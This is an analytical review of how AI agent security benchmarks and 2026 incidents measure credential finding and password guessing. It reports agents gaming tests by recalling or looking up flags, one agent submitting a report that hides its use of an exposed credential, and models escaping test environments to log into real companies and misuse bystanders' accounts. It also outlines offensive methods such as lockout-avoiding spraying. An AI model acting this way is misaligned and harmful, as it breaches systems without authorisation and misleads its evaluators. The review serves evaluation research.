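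In a test, every password belongs to a known entry in a file. A real attacker also has to find out which services a person uses, where the login page is and what username goes with the account. Public information that might help guess a password, such as someone's hobbies, doesn't reveal where they bank.

Finally, the test program checks each guess and records the successes, while an agent at a live login has to work out from the response whether the password was right. A request for a one-time code may mean the password was right, even though the agent has not yet logged in. A locked account may reject the correct password with the same message as a wrong one, and an agent that doesn't recognise the lockout will rule out the correct password.

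## Benchmarks in which an agent must find or guess a credential

Unlike password-guessing experiments, benchmarks for agents include a login. A simulated machine accepts or refuses each password, and the agent has to find that machine, notice the login and decide which passwords to try. But few benchmarks score this work separately. Getting a credential is usually one step towards a flag, so an agent that gets the password but fails at a later step can score zero.

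### A weak password and unlimited guesses

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) shows this most clearly, although its results are dated because the models are from 2024. It sets agents 33 tasks, each with at least one vulnerable machine and a separate workstation from which to attack it. Twenty-two tasks resemble exercises from a security course, and eleven use known flaws in real software. The benchmark divides each task into milestones, so its results show the password step separately.

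In the five access control tasks, the agent must log in to a Linux machine and then gain administrator rights. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o got the login credentials in all five tasks but solved only one. Across the whole benchmark, it solved 7 of the 33 tasks alone and 21 when a person divided the work into smaller pieces.

GPT-4o's perfect record is weak evidence of skill at guessing. The agent used a standard program that tries passwords one after another, and the login let it keep trying. In the simplest task, the planted password is "password". GPT-4o recognised that the login was worth attacking and ran the program correctly, but the tasks did not test how well it would choose passwords if it had only ten tries.

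Gioacchini and colleagues ran the simplest task five times on each of six models. The task has eight milestones; the third is finding the password and the fourth is logging in.

| Model | Runs solved | Average milestones in failed runs | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | Lost track of the situation |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 5 | 4.4 | Answers in the wrong format |
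| o1-mini | 0 of 5 | 2.2 | Lost track of the situation |
| o1-preview | 0 of 5 | 1.0 | Safeguards against misuse |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0.4 | Lost track of the situation |

GPT-4o mini has a success rate of zero, but if it passed the milestones in order, it must have found the password in at least three of its five runs. Those runs reached 22 milestones in total. If it had found the password in only two runs, the total could have been at most 20, with seven milestones in each of those two and two in each of the other three. The success rate of o1-preview is also zero, but that doesn't measure its skill with passwords either, because its safeguards stopped it before it reached the password step.

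*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system built on a fine-tuned open model that completed nearly 80% of sub-tasks and beat the AutoPenBench baselines. The GPT-4o agent's average is about 52% when it gets credit for partial progress as well as for solved tasks. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the sub-tasks may not correspond to AutoPenBench's milestones, and neither figure measures performance on passwords separately.

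### Password attacks in a simulated company

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) uses a more realistic network, in which too many wrong guesses can lock an account. The testbed, Game of Active Directory, is a public training network with deliberately insecure settings, five Windows servers and simulated activity from several users. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. The agent starts inside the network without an account, as if an attacker had already got past the outer defences. It used OpenAI's o1 to make plans and GPT-4o to carry them out.

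Happe and Cito made six runs of two hours each. The agent took over one to three accounts in every run, for a total of 11 takeovers of five different accounts. They report an average cost of $17.47 per account, which is the mean of the six runs' averages. Dividing the total cost by the 11 takeovers gives about $12.60.

Much of the password work was offline guessing. The agent collected data that the servers had encrypted with keys made from users' passwords, then used its own machine to test passwords from the RockYou leak against that data. Professional testers who read the logs assigned 62 of the agent's tasks to ATT&CK's Brute Force category, more than to any other. That category includes offline cracking, so the count doesn't show how often the agent guessed at a live login.

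The agent's instructions ruled out brute force against live logins but allowed password spraying. The agent noticed that the usernames came from the television series *Game of Thrones* and proposed passwords based on the characters' titles and 2022, given in its instructions as the year the network was set up. Happe and Cito thought this ability particularly valuable, but they don't report how many accounts such guesses opened. The agent was also careful to avoid lockouts, as its instructions required. In one run, it divided the usernames into groups and spaced out its guesses by doing other work in between.

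Happe and Cito gave the agent a list of likely usernames to stand in for the search of public sources that would normally come before such guesses. They took the idea from a published guide to the testbed, whose writer had built a similar list from the Internet Movie Database.

Files in the network's shared folders also contained credentials. The agent recognised a plain-text password in a script whenever it analysed that script, but it failed to decrypt a password in another file. A third file held a message between two of the characters. The agent picked out their names but didn't connect them with their accounts, and it overlooked a word that it should have tried as a password. This message is the closest the experiment comes to using personal information, because nothing in it marks the word as a password, and a reader has to know something about the people to recognise it.

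More than a third of the agent's commands were invalid, and 94% of its attempts to use one cracking program failed, mostly because it supplied the data in the wrong format. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested current models on the same testbed, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.6, but it gave every model working credentials at the start, so its results can't show whether newer models are better at getting the first account.

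### Credentials that are there to find

Finding a password in a file requires different skills from guessing one. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) has 15 tasks that cover ATT&CK's tactics. In the task for the Credential Access tactic, the agent must find the administrator's password in an extremely long command history and use it to read a file. Two other tasks depend on a password, but none of the 15 requires the agent to guess one from facts about a person.

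3CB covers 14 models from 2024 and earlier, so its results are also out of date. Each combination of model, task and set-up tested was run at least ten times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall. Details unrelated to security made a large difference. For example, GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in one data format than in another. 3CB ranks the command-history task among its four hardest. The task was kept private so that attackers couldn't use it to train agents.

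Finding a password in a large body of text was among the hardest tasks for agents in 2024. It looks much easier now, judging by how well a model did in Carlini and colleagues' search of the Enron emails.

3CB counts a model as capable of a task if any attempt succeeds. A model that finds the password in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and some combinations had up to 228 runs. This rule is reasonable for a file, which an attacker can search as often as they like, but it would be too generous for a login, because a real account doesn't return to its starting state after each failed attempt.

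### Partial credit

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepRed, a benchmark that gives partial credit for progress on ten practice machines from a public website. For each machine, Al-Kaswan and colleagues turned a published solution into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a credential or gaining administrator rights. They tested ten models three times on every machine, for a total of 300 runs, and allowed up to 60 actions per run. One language model summarised each log and another decided which checkpoints the agent had passed. Agreement with human raters was 0.72 for the best pair of models, compared with 0.78 between the humans themselves, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

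The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, passed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The next best passed 22%, and the weakest 5%. The descriptions of four machines mention recovering a credential or a login key:

| Machine | Credential step | Average checkpoints passed, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Whitedoor | Recover credentials after getting limited control through a web page | 24.6% |
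| Nexus | Extract credentials from a database through a software flaw | 15.2% |
| HelpDesk | Recover credentials after reading files through a software flaw | 14.8% |
| Fuzzz | Find hidden directories and recover a login key | 10.1% |

Whitedoor was the easiest of the ten machines and Fuzzz was the hardest. The four machines average about 16% and the other six about 19%, a difference that means little with so few machines. These percentages also combine the credential step with all the others. In each case the credential lies behind an earlier obstacle, so an agent that failed at that obstacle never got to look for the credential.

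A checkpoint list based on one solution can also penalise an agent for taking a shortcut. An agent that guessed the password at the start would get in but could miss the credit for the flaw it skipped. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the manually reviewed runs, but they recommend separate checkpoints for each route where a machine has more than one.

The 35% isn't an upper limit for the models of 2026. To keep costs down, Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded the most expensive models, and they used one general-purpose agent program for the rest. Stronger models have done much better on other security tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

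The security company Irregular, which ran the May 2026 test of Gemini, saw a similar jump. According to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on its hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Those tasks involve finding and combining software flaws, working out undocumented network protocols and breaking unfamiliar cryptography. Models that improved this much at those tasks probably also got at least somewhat better at finding credentials, but the scores don't measure that.

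### Credentials within longer attacks

UK AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the agent has to steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. The study used five runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It scored progress by nine milestones, each covering several steps, so a run's score may not show whether the agent stopped for lack of a credential. Stealing credentials inside a network also differs from guessing them or finding them in public.

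Companies' published ratings can be even broader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for a family of three models, treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity. Because this rating covers the whole field, a model could earn it by being good at exploiting flaws and still be mediocre at guessing passwords.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is the benchmark closest to the problem of finding credentials from scattered information. Irregular builds its scenarios from real incidents and keeps them private so that models can't have seen the solutions in training. In some scenarios, the model has to pick out credentials from simulated recordings of meetings. Others include simulated employees, some more cautious than others, and company websites and internal wikis where a systematic search turns up useful information. Monitoring tools react to what the attacker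 does. Irregular's description of the benchmark gives no scores for any model.

### The planted answer

In all of these tests, somebody chose the password for the purpose of the test. An invented example shows why this matters.

One task uses a fictional bicycle workshop, Tarn & Hollis, whose staff page lists six employees, the year the firm opened and the name of the workshop cat. The only login belongs to the office manager, and the task's author sets its password to the cat's name followed by the year. An agent reads the page and gets in on its fourth guess.

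The task's author, not an office manager, chose the password, knowing what was on the page and that the task needed a solution. The agent's success therefore doesn't prove that it can turn public information into a password that a real office manager would choose. The author's choice alone sets the difficulty. With the same page and login, the same agent could guess the world's most common password without using the page, but no agent could guess a long random string.

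The point can be put in the terms of guessing theory. Let q(x) be the probability that a task author plants the password x, and p(x) the probability that a real office manager uses it. Let G be the set of the agent's first b guesses. Then

expected score in the test = sum of q(x) over all x in G

success against real people = sum of p(x) over all x in G

The two sums are sure to match only if authors choose passwords the way employees do. Suppose an agent's ten guesses cover 60% of the passwords authors would plant but only 2% of those real employees use. The agent would then succeed at about 12 of 20 benchmark firms like Tarn & Hollis, while a real attacker making the same guesses would get into one account in fifty. The 60% is invented, but the 2% is close to Bonneau's result for ten guesses at Yahoo. A benchmark can also understate an agent's success, since an author who wants a difficult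 task may choose a more obscure password than most employees would.

A hundred attempts at the Tarn & Hollis login show how consistently the agent finds one particular password, and testing a hundred models shows how many of them find it. Both results depend on one author's choice of password, and more runs don't remove that dependence.

The model and the author may also have learned from the same material. Security courses, practice machines and published solutions reuse certain patterns for weak passwords, and a model's training data probably includes many of them. Happe and Cito report that their agent tried passwords made of a season and a year, and they note that similar passwords appear in certification exams for security testers. A successful guess may therefore show only that the model and the author learned the same patterns.

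That shared idea may still be partly right. The professional testers Happe and Cito spoke with informally also saw value in the agent's suggestions, and such testers work on real company networks. Some employees surely use passwords of this kind, but a planted password can't show how many.

With an exposed credential, the author's idea of a typical password matters less, because an agent can recognise an API key whoever put it there. But the author still decides where to leave the key and guarantees that there is one to find. Against real companies,

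chance of entry = chance that a usable credential is exposed × chance that the agent finds it if it is

A benchmark plants a key in every task, which sets the first factor, the chance that a usable key is exposed, to 1. If an agent finds 80% of planted keys but only one company in twenty has exposed a usable key, it will get into 4% of companies. An agent in a capture-the-flag task also has a reason to keep looking, because it can assume that a solution exists. A real attacker may spend days on a company that has exposed nothing.

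### How a closed test changes the score

Agents score higher when a benchmark doesn't limit attempts, and how much higher depends on the planted password. If the password is 50,000th on the agent's list, a program making ten guesses a second reaches it in about 83 minutes, but NIST's limit would stop the attack long before that. A limit would hardly matter for AutoPenBench's simplest task, where the password is "password", because any sensible list has it near the top, though a blocklist would have ruled that password out.

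Resetting the machines between runs weakens any limit the test enforces on failed logins. If an account locks after 100 failures and the test has ten runs, the agent gets up to 1,000 guesses at the same account, though many will be repeats if it remembers nothing from earlier runs. An attacker at a real login with the same limit would get only 100.

Agents also score higher because most capture-the-flag tasks have no defender to notice a burst of failed logins, block the agent's address or change a stolen password. Al-Kaswan and colleagues say that such tasks leave out stealth and interaction with defenders. This omission matters most for online guessing, and less for offline guessing or a credential that works on the first try.

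But a test without defenders often has no other staff either, which can lower scores. Real employees answer messages, mention project names in meetings and sometimes give a password to a person who asks convincingly. An agent that is good at getting information from people can't use that skill when the test has no people in it. Irregular's simulated employees address this, although their behaviour depends on their designers' beliefs about real staff.

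Limits on effort also lower scores. When Happe and Cito stopped their runs after two hours, the agent still had an average of 6.5 promising leads. A patient attacker could have followed them all. Extra time doesn't help every agent, though. The models in DeepRed made most of their progress in the first 20 actions, then tended to get lost or repeat commands that had already failed.

The effect of the web depends on whether the test blocks or simulates it. A simulated web tends to make research too easy. The Tarn & Hollis page, for example, is short, current and true, and nearly everything on it is there for a reason. On the real web, an agent would have to distinguish the office manager from other people with the same name, ignore pages years out of date, and work out which of hundreds of facts might matter to a password.

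A closed web makes some attacks impossible. A fictional employee has no old leaked password for the agent to build on, and a fictional firm has no former contractor who accidentally published a working key. A closed test therefore doesn't measure how well an agent can find such things.

Connecting the test to the internet doesn't by itself give the target a public history to search. DeepRed allows web searches but filters out the flags and known solutions. The agent can look up general techniques, but it can't research its target. An open connection can also expose real credentials to the agent. OpenAI reports that in one UK AISI range exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

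## Audits of how agents obtained the answer

Most benchmarks give a shortcut the same score as the planned exploit, so several groups of researchers read traces in 2026 to find out how often agents had taken shortcuts. They mostly traced where the flag came from, which is easier than tracing where a password came from but sometimes measures something different.

### From a log to a label

CTF-ABACUS, the most detailed of these methods, appeared in August 2026. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag tasks from four existing benchmarks. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each attempt could cost at most $3.

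All six models ran in the same agent program, in which a planner assigns work to helper agents. Milner and colleagues merge the planner's and helpers' logs into one chronological list. A language-model judge then labels each step with a phase of the attack (such as gathering information, looking for weaknesses or exploiting one) and a technique from a standard catalogue such as ATT&CK.

The next job is to locate the flag's first appearance, its submission and the first step that genuinely exploits the target. A program can read the first two directly from the log. The exploit takes judgement, because Milner and colleagues have no reference solutions to compare the runs with. Where the flag first appears, and whether an exploit came before it, decides the label:

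| Where the flag first appears | Label |
|---|---|
| In the target's output, after an exploit | Genuine solve |
| In the target's output, with no exploit before it | Undemonstrated exploit |
| In an outside source, such as a website | Looked up |
| Only in the agent's own reasoning | Human reviewers choose between derived, recalled, leaked, guessed and unclear |

"Derived" means that the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, and "leaked" means that the flag was accidentally included in the material the agent received for the run.

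Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, separately labelled every run to guard against bias towards agents from a judge's own model family. Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the six models under test, and the main results use its labels. Security researchers judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" labels, so the second label is somewhat less reliable.

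Other audits have had much less success with traces. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model read traces from 26 tasks and judged whether the agent had cheated the scoring system. It was right in 36.4% of trials, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The model was not given the scoring program or a record of how the test machine was set up, so it could not determine whether a trick had affected the score. Milner and colleagues have an easier problem, because a flag is a distinctive string that a program can search for. Guessed passwords are harder to search for, because a password such as "admin" may occur in a trace dozens of times before the agent types it into a login.

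### How many flags had an exploit behind them

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The percentages and partial counts that Milner and colleagues report give this breakdown:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through an attack visible in the trace | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed, so that the agent could read it without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
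| Recalled or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

A verified exploit supported 62 to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Most of the unsupported flags came from tasks that left the flag accessible, and few came from models' memories. Human reviewers examined all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning and found that the model had recalled nine and guessed only one.

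When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a visible attack, the six models' scores fell by a reported 17.4 to 22.6%. These figures must be percentage points, because 27% of all recovered flags lacked a visible attack, so relative drops would average about 27%, above the reported range. The rule is strict because it excludes the 115 derived flags, even though working out the answer is a legitimate way to solve some puzzles. Crediting those flags would reduce the average drop from roughly 20 points to 12.

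Verification also changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only six models, a few changes in rank are enough to produce that figure. The correction varied far more by benchmark than by model, ranging from 11.4 points on one benchmark to 29.8 on another, so the results don't show that some models cheat much more than others.

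Removing the bad tasks would not solve the problem, because in 40.3% of the 196 tasks where agents recovered at least one flag, some recoveries had an attack behind them and others did not. Simple checks on the traces don't work either. A rule that looked for keywords in the command that produced the flag marked as suspicious 28.2% of the flags with an attack behind them and 29.0% of those without one. The same action can be honest work in one run and a shortcut in another. For example, searching a program file for readable text is ordinary analysis, but it can also reveal a flag that the task's author forgot to hide.

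In both cases that Milner and colleagues describe at length, the agent couldn't reach its target. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it had to examine, remarked that the challenge was well known and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target website, so it found the organisers' published solution and read the flag there. A fault in the test set-up can therefore appear in the results as a solved task.

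### Reused tasks and web search

Recall and lookup matter more when the tasks are old and the agent can search the web. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 180 tasks from past competitions and in five live competitions. The models solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones, for which nobody had yet published solutions. The live tasks may have been harder. Ratings from a competition website suggest that the difficulty was comparable, but they are a coarse measure, and Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive.

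Their experiment with web search gives more direct evidence. One agent program solved 12.59% of the reused tasks without search and 24.07% with it, a rise from 68 solves to 130 across three models and 180 tasks. The logs contained 71 lookups of existing answers. The agent copied the flag directly in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. These lookups could account for all 62 extra solves, although Lee and colleagues don't match individual lookups to solves. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag.

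Lee and colleagues count searching as cheating only when the agent relies on an existing solution to the same task, since human competitors routinely look up techniques. They also told agents without the added search tool to ignore any prior knowledge of the task, and solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Part of that drop may come from the models also not using helpful general knowledge.

### A security vendor's audit

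*Watching Agents Work* describes an audit that Koyalwar presented at a security conference in August 2026. He works for ProjectDiscovery, which sells a security-testing agent and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. He ran Anthropic models and four open models against web applications from a benchmark called Argus, and gave the models no source code or hints. He discarded six of the benchmark's 60 applications as broken.

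In one run, the model had a working SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a web form, by its sixth turn. At turn eleven, it found an exposed credential and used it to get the flag instead. Its final report described a clean solve and did not mention the credential.

Koyalwar's counts are harder to rely on:

- He writes that he read every failure in an "admissible set", which he doesn't define. Of 54 failures, one was a failure to find the flaw, and in 46 the model attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish. He leaves the other seven unexplained.
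- Fifty-four is also the number of usable targets, and it is too low to be the number of all failed runs. His best open model failed on nine targets. Two models from one family solved 32 and 26, which would add 50 failures if both faced all 54 targets.
- He found that half of all solves departed from the intended path and that "27% of them" used a different genuine exploit. He gives no totals, and the 27% could refer to all solves or only to that half.
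- Six tasks gave up the flag without any exploit, one of them through an exposed credential. He doesn't say whether these are the six he had discarded.
- In a subset of runs, roughly a quarter reached the flag by a side route, but he doesn't give the size of the subset.

According to the notice for ProjectDiscovery's webinar *Benchmark Scores Are a False Flag*, the auditor read every run by hand. In his own account, he says only that he read the failures by hand. The audit is good evidence that agents sometimes take a flag with an exposed credential and don't report it, but we can't infer from it how often they do.

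### The flag, the flaw and the password

Koyalwar writes that guessing "is not a shortcut" and that it almost always worked. Milner and colleagues found one lucky guess among 127 flags. These findings are about different things, so they don't conflict, and neither is about passwords.

Koyalwar uses "guessing" to mean guessing the likely flaw. A model recognises a familiar pattern on a web page and tests for the weakness that usually goes with it, instead of working through the whole site. Experienced testers have such hunches too. A wrong guess takes a little time, and the model can then try another. Unlike a wrong password, it doesn't normally count towards an attempt limit.

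Guessing the flag means submitting a string without having seen it. Nobody can reliably guess a random flag. In an earlier test on Argus, ProjectDiscovery found that some of the original flags were ordinary phrases with digits in place of letters, which are easy to guess, and replaced all of them with random strings. Some models also invented flags in the right format. Checking each submission against the exact value caught three or four of these.

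An audit of how agents obtained flags can miss password guessing. Suppose an agent guesses an administrator's password, logs in and reads the flag from a file. The flag first appears in the target's output, so under CTF-ABACUS the run is a genuine solve if the judge counts the login as an exploit and an undemonstrated exploit otherwise. The run is not labeled "guessed" in either case, so the single lucky guess among 127 does not measure how often agents guessed passwords.

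Audits can miss recalled passwords in a similar way. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports a check for memorised answers on two benchmarks, one of them AutoPenBench. The check looks for flags that agents submitted before doing much with the target, or that no earlier output supports. Successful runs generally showed neither sign. But the check would miss an agent that remembered a machine's password from a published walkthrough, because the agent could log in and read the flag in the normal way.

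### When the shortcut is the attack

To succeed in *ExploitGym* (2026), an agent must capture the flag with an exploit that targets the flaw named in the task. A judge model reads the whole trace to check this, so an agent that reached the flag with a guessed password would fail. That is reasonable in a benchmark for writing exploits, but guessing the same password at a company would let an intruder in.

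Whether using an exposed credential counts as a genuine solve also depends on the task. In Koyalwar's audit, the credential was a side route in a task about SQL injection. One task in Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* is modelled on a real hack of a major supplier of customer-management software, and its weakness is secrets exposed in code repositories. Finding a credential is the intended solution to that task, so an auditor would label it a genuine solve.

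A shortcut counts as an attack only if a real target would offer the same source. A forgotten key in a public repository qualifies, and so does a factory password that the agent remembers from a device's manual. An agent could not repeat an attack on a real target by copying a flag, using a key that belongs to the testing equipment, or reading a practice machine's password in a published walkthrough. Flags are worthless outside the exercise, and no company publishes the solution to its own network.

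The agent's intentions matter less in these audits than in others, because an exposed password opens the account whether or not the agent realised that it was departing from the intended method. For general agent benchmarks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) normally classes a run as cheating only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly chose the trick.

### Labels for a credential task

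A test of credential guessing would have to trace the credential as well as the flag, and to split some of the existing labels:

| Label for the credential | What the auditor looks for | Could it work against a real company? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted through a flaw | The agent exploits a flaw before the credential appears | Yes, but it measures skill at exploiting |
| Found exposed | The credential appears in the target's public material before the login | Yes, if someone has left one there |
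| Found in test material | The source is a published solution, the test equipment or an earlier run | No |
| Recalled default | No earlier output contains it, and it matches the factory setting | Yes, if the owner never changed it |
| Recalled solution | No earlier output contains it, and it matches a published walkthrough | No |
| Guessed as a common password | No earlier output contains it, and it is on lists of popular passwords | Yes, within the attempt limit |
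| Guessed from public facts | Earlier output contains the facts but not the finished password | Yes, if real staff choose passwords that way |

An agent can change a task for the agents tested after it. ProjectDiscovery found that a single run changed about nine of the 60 Argus tasks, for example when an agent altered the administrator's password. The next agent then faces a different login unless the tester resets the machine.

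Recalling and guessing are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the password appears in the trace without a source. The model's reasoning may show which one happened, but Koyalwar notes that closed models provide only a summary of their reasoning, which leaves out much of what he needed. A tester can also distinguish the two by changing the facts of the task. In the invented Tarn & Hollis task, the tester could rename the cat on the staff page and update the password, which contains the cat's name, to match. An agent that derives the password from the page would still log in, while one that remembers the old password would fail.

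One label per run may not be enough either. A study by Bobby Kuzma in the programme of BSides Las Vegas (2026) covers 95 exercises in which human testers attacked a client's systems. The testers went back and forth between obtaining credentials and exploring the network an average of 12 times per exercise. An agent that works the same way might guess its first password, find the second in a file and extract the third through a flaw, so each credential needs its own label. Outsiders can't yet apply such labels to the 2026 tests that reached real companies, because the full traces are not public.

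If the agent guessed a password, the auditor should also record how many wrong guesses it made first, on how many accounts, and whether the login limited the number of attempts.

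## Security tests in which models entered real companies' systems

In May 2026 the security company Irregular ran a capture-the-flag exercise on Google's Gemini, and the model got into the systems of three real companies. Nobody had set up passwords or keys for the model to find, so the case is closer to a real attack than any benchmark is. But it is much less well documented than the benchmarks. Google has published no traces, and most of what outsiders know comes from press reports that followed a September article in *The Wall Street Journal*.

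### Gemini in May 2026

In *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, Sabin (2026) reports that Gemini's task was to retrieve information from software run by a fictional company inside a test environment. Irregular said the model wasn't supposed to have internet access, but a connection was open by mistake. The fictional company also had the same name as a real one.

A made-up company's name leads only to simulated machines in a sealed test network, but if the test has an open internet connection, the name can lead to a real company that uses it. For example, an agent whose target is a fictional bicycle workshop called Tarn & Hollis could reach the login page of a real workshop with that name, if one existed, and have no obvious reason to think it had left the exercise.

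The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini got into the company with the shared name by guessing a password. The other two entries began with web searches for the company's name. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said these searches led the model to public repositories containing other companies' credentials, which it used to log in. Those two companies had no other connection with the exercise.

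Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases after determining that it was in a real company's systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the model took no information and attributes the incident to human error. The earliest of Anthropic's similar incidents happened in April, before the May date that led TechRadar to suggest Gemini might be the first model to get out of a test in this way.

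A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations typically had internet access. If that is right, the open connection may not have been a simple mistake, and many other runs may have had it too.

### What the guess could mean

The Business Times writes that Gemini guessed a password, while Sabin writes that it guessed passwords until it gained access. Both accounts can be true, but neither source reports how many guesses Gemini made, how long they took or whether the login limited attempts.

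The number of guesses greatly affects how to interpret a successful login. Success on the third try would suggest that the password was a factory default or very common, or that the model made a good guess based on what it knew about the company. If the model needed 50,000 tries, its success would mainly show that the login didn't limit attempts, and a simple script with a list of popular passwords could have done the same.

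Google and Irregular have also not explained whether public information helped with the guess. Adkins said in her statement, quoted by TechRadar, that the model "found public information online and guessed credentials". This could mean that Gemini based its guess on what it had read about the company, but it could equally refer to the repositories in two of the cases and the guess in the third. Gemini would have needed no research to guess a password like "admin", but if the password was a product name followed by a year, the case would be real-world evidence of targeted guessing, which researchers have so far measured on files of leaked passwords.

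Gulf News' *Password guessing, leaked logins let Google AI breach unintended targets* adds that Google and Irregular did not name the companies or the version of Gemini. Without the version, readers can't compare the result with Gemini's benchmark scores or tell whether a newer model would do better. We also don't know what the guessed account allowed its user to do. An account that can only read a product catalogue is much less useful to an intruder than an administrator's, so a company may protect it less carefully.

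### Google's account and its critics

Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and said the three companies suffered no harm. There is a reasonable case that it wasn't misalignment, since the exercise told the model to break into a company and the model apparently took the real sites for part of the exercise. It then stopped without being told to, which at least one of Anthropic's models didn't do in a similar position.

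But Gemini stopped only after it had logged in. Anthropic judged that one of its own models, which also stopped by itself, had gone further than it should have before stopping. By that standard, Gemini's conduct was better than continuing but not good. Before trying the credentials, a more careful model might have checked why a search for one company had produced another company's credentials. It is hard to say how much more careful Gemini could have been, because Google hasn't published what the model saw before each login or what led it to conclude that the companies were real.

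Most of the published criticism concerns Google's silence. Irregular told Google in late July that Gemini had entered the companies' systems, and Google confirmed this on 18 September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. Willison, a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents, objects in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (2026) that Google knew in July and chose not to disclose it. He also joked that Gemini was "apparently less determined than other models". In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot criticizes Google for keeping the matter quiet for months, although Google confirmed it about seven or eight weeks after Irregular's notice.

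Google said in its defence that the model had caused no damage, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems and report them. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites researchers and sets rules for them, and these three companies had invited nobody. Bounty hunters also report what they find, usually quickly because they want to be paid. Google learned of the May entries only in late July, so for about two months it could not have warned anyone. During that time, anybody else who searched the public repositories could presumably have found the credentials.

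For judging the model's ability, it makes little difference whether it stopped. By then the passwords had already worked.

### Exposed credentials in OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. Much of the attack relied on previously unknown software flaws and on credentials the models stole along the way. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) also acknowledged that its models had found and used publicly exposed credentials on other services. This involved four accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and "a few accounts" more in other evaluations.

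The models used one of the four accounts to relay their traffic and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, and OpenAI says neither contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

The relay may not belong in this list. OpenAI's later technical report describes a relay that ran through an application that required no login and was hosted on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted by Willison, likewise said that a customer had published an endpoint anyone on the internet could use. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an unnamed source, that Modal was one of the four services OpenAI reported. If this relay is the one in the July update, the models used exposed credentials on at most three of the four accounts.

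The use of the storage account is better documented. By 9 July, the agents had a publicly exposed credential for a public repository that belonged to a user of a service OpenAI calls Organization 1. For the next four days, they used that user's account to store stolen credentials, attack code and responses from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found no evidence of any other effect on Organization 1. The user was a bystander whose account had free space, and a company that worries only about intruders who want its data could easily overlook the risk of its accounts being used for storage.

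The agents also found exposed credentials for Hugging Face itself. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 10 July one agent pieced together 14 credentials that allowed it to make changes, confirmed that they worked and shared them with other agents. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, tested exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and used them to create a new repository.

Credential sharing among agents complicates any count. One agent read ten protected rows of a dataset using a credential from a message board that the agents had set up among themselves. Another agent had stolen that credential from one of Hugging Face's servers, so the agent that read the rows had neither guessed it nor found it in public. If ten agents log in with a credential that one of them discovered, there are ten logins but only one discovery. An auditor who read only the later agents' traces could easily credit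 each of them with finding a credential.

OpenAI has also disclosed a case involving Irregular. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that a fictional target's name matched a real domain and that the model exploited the real website. The statement does not mention a credential.

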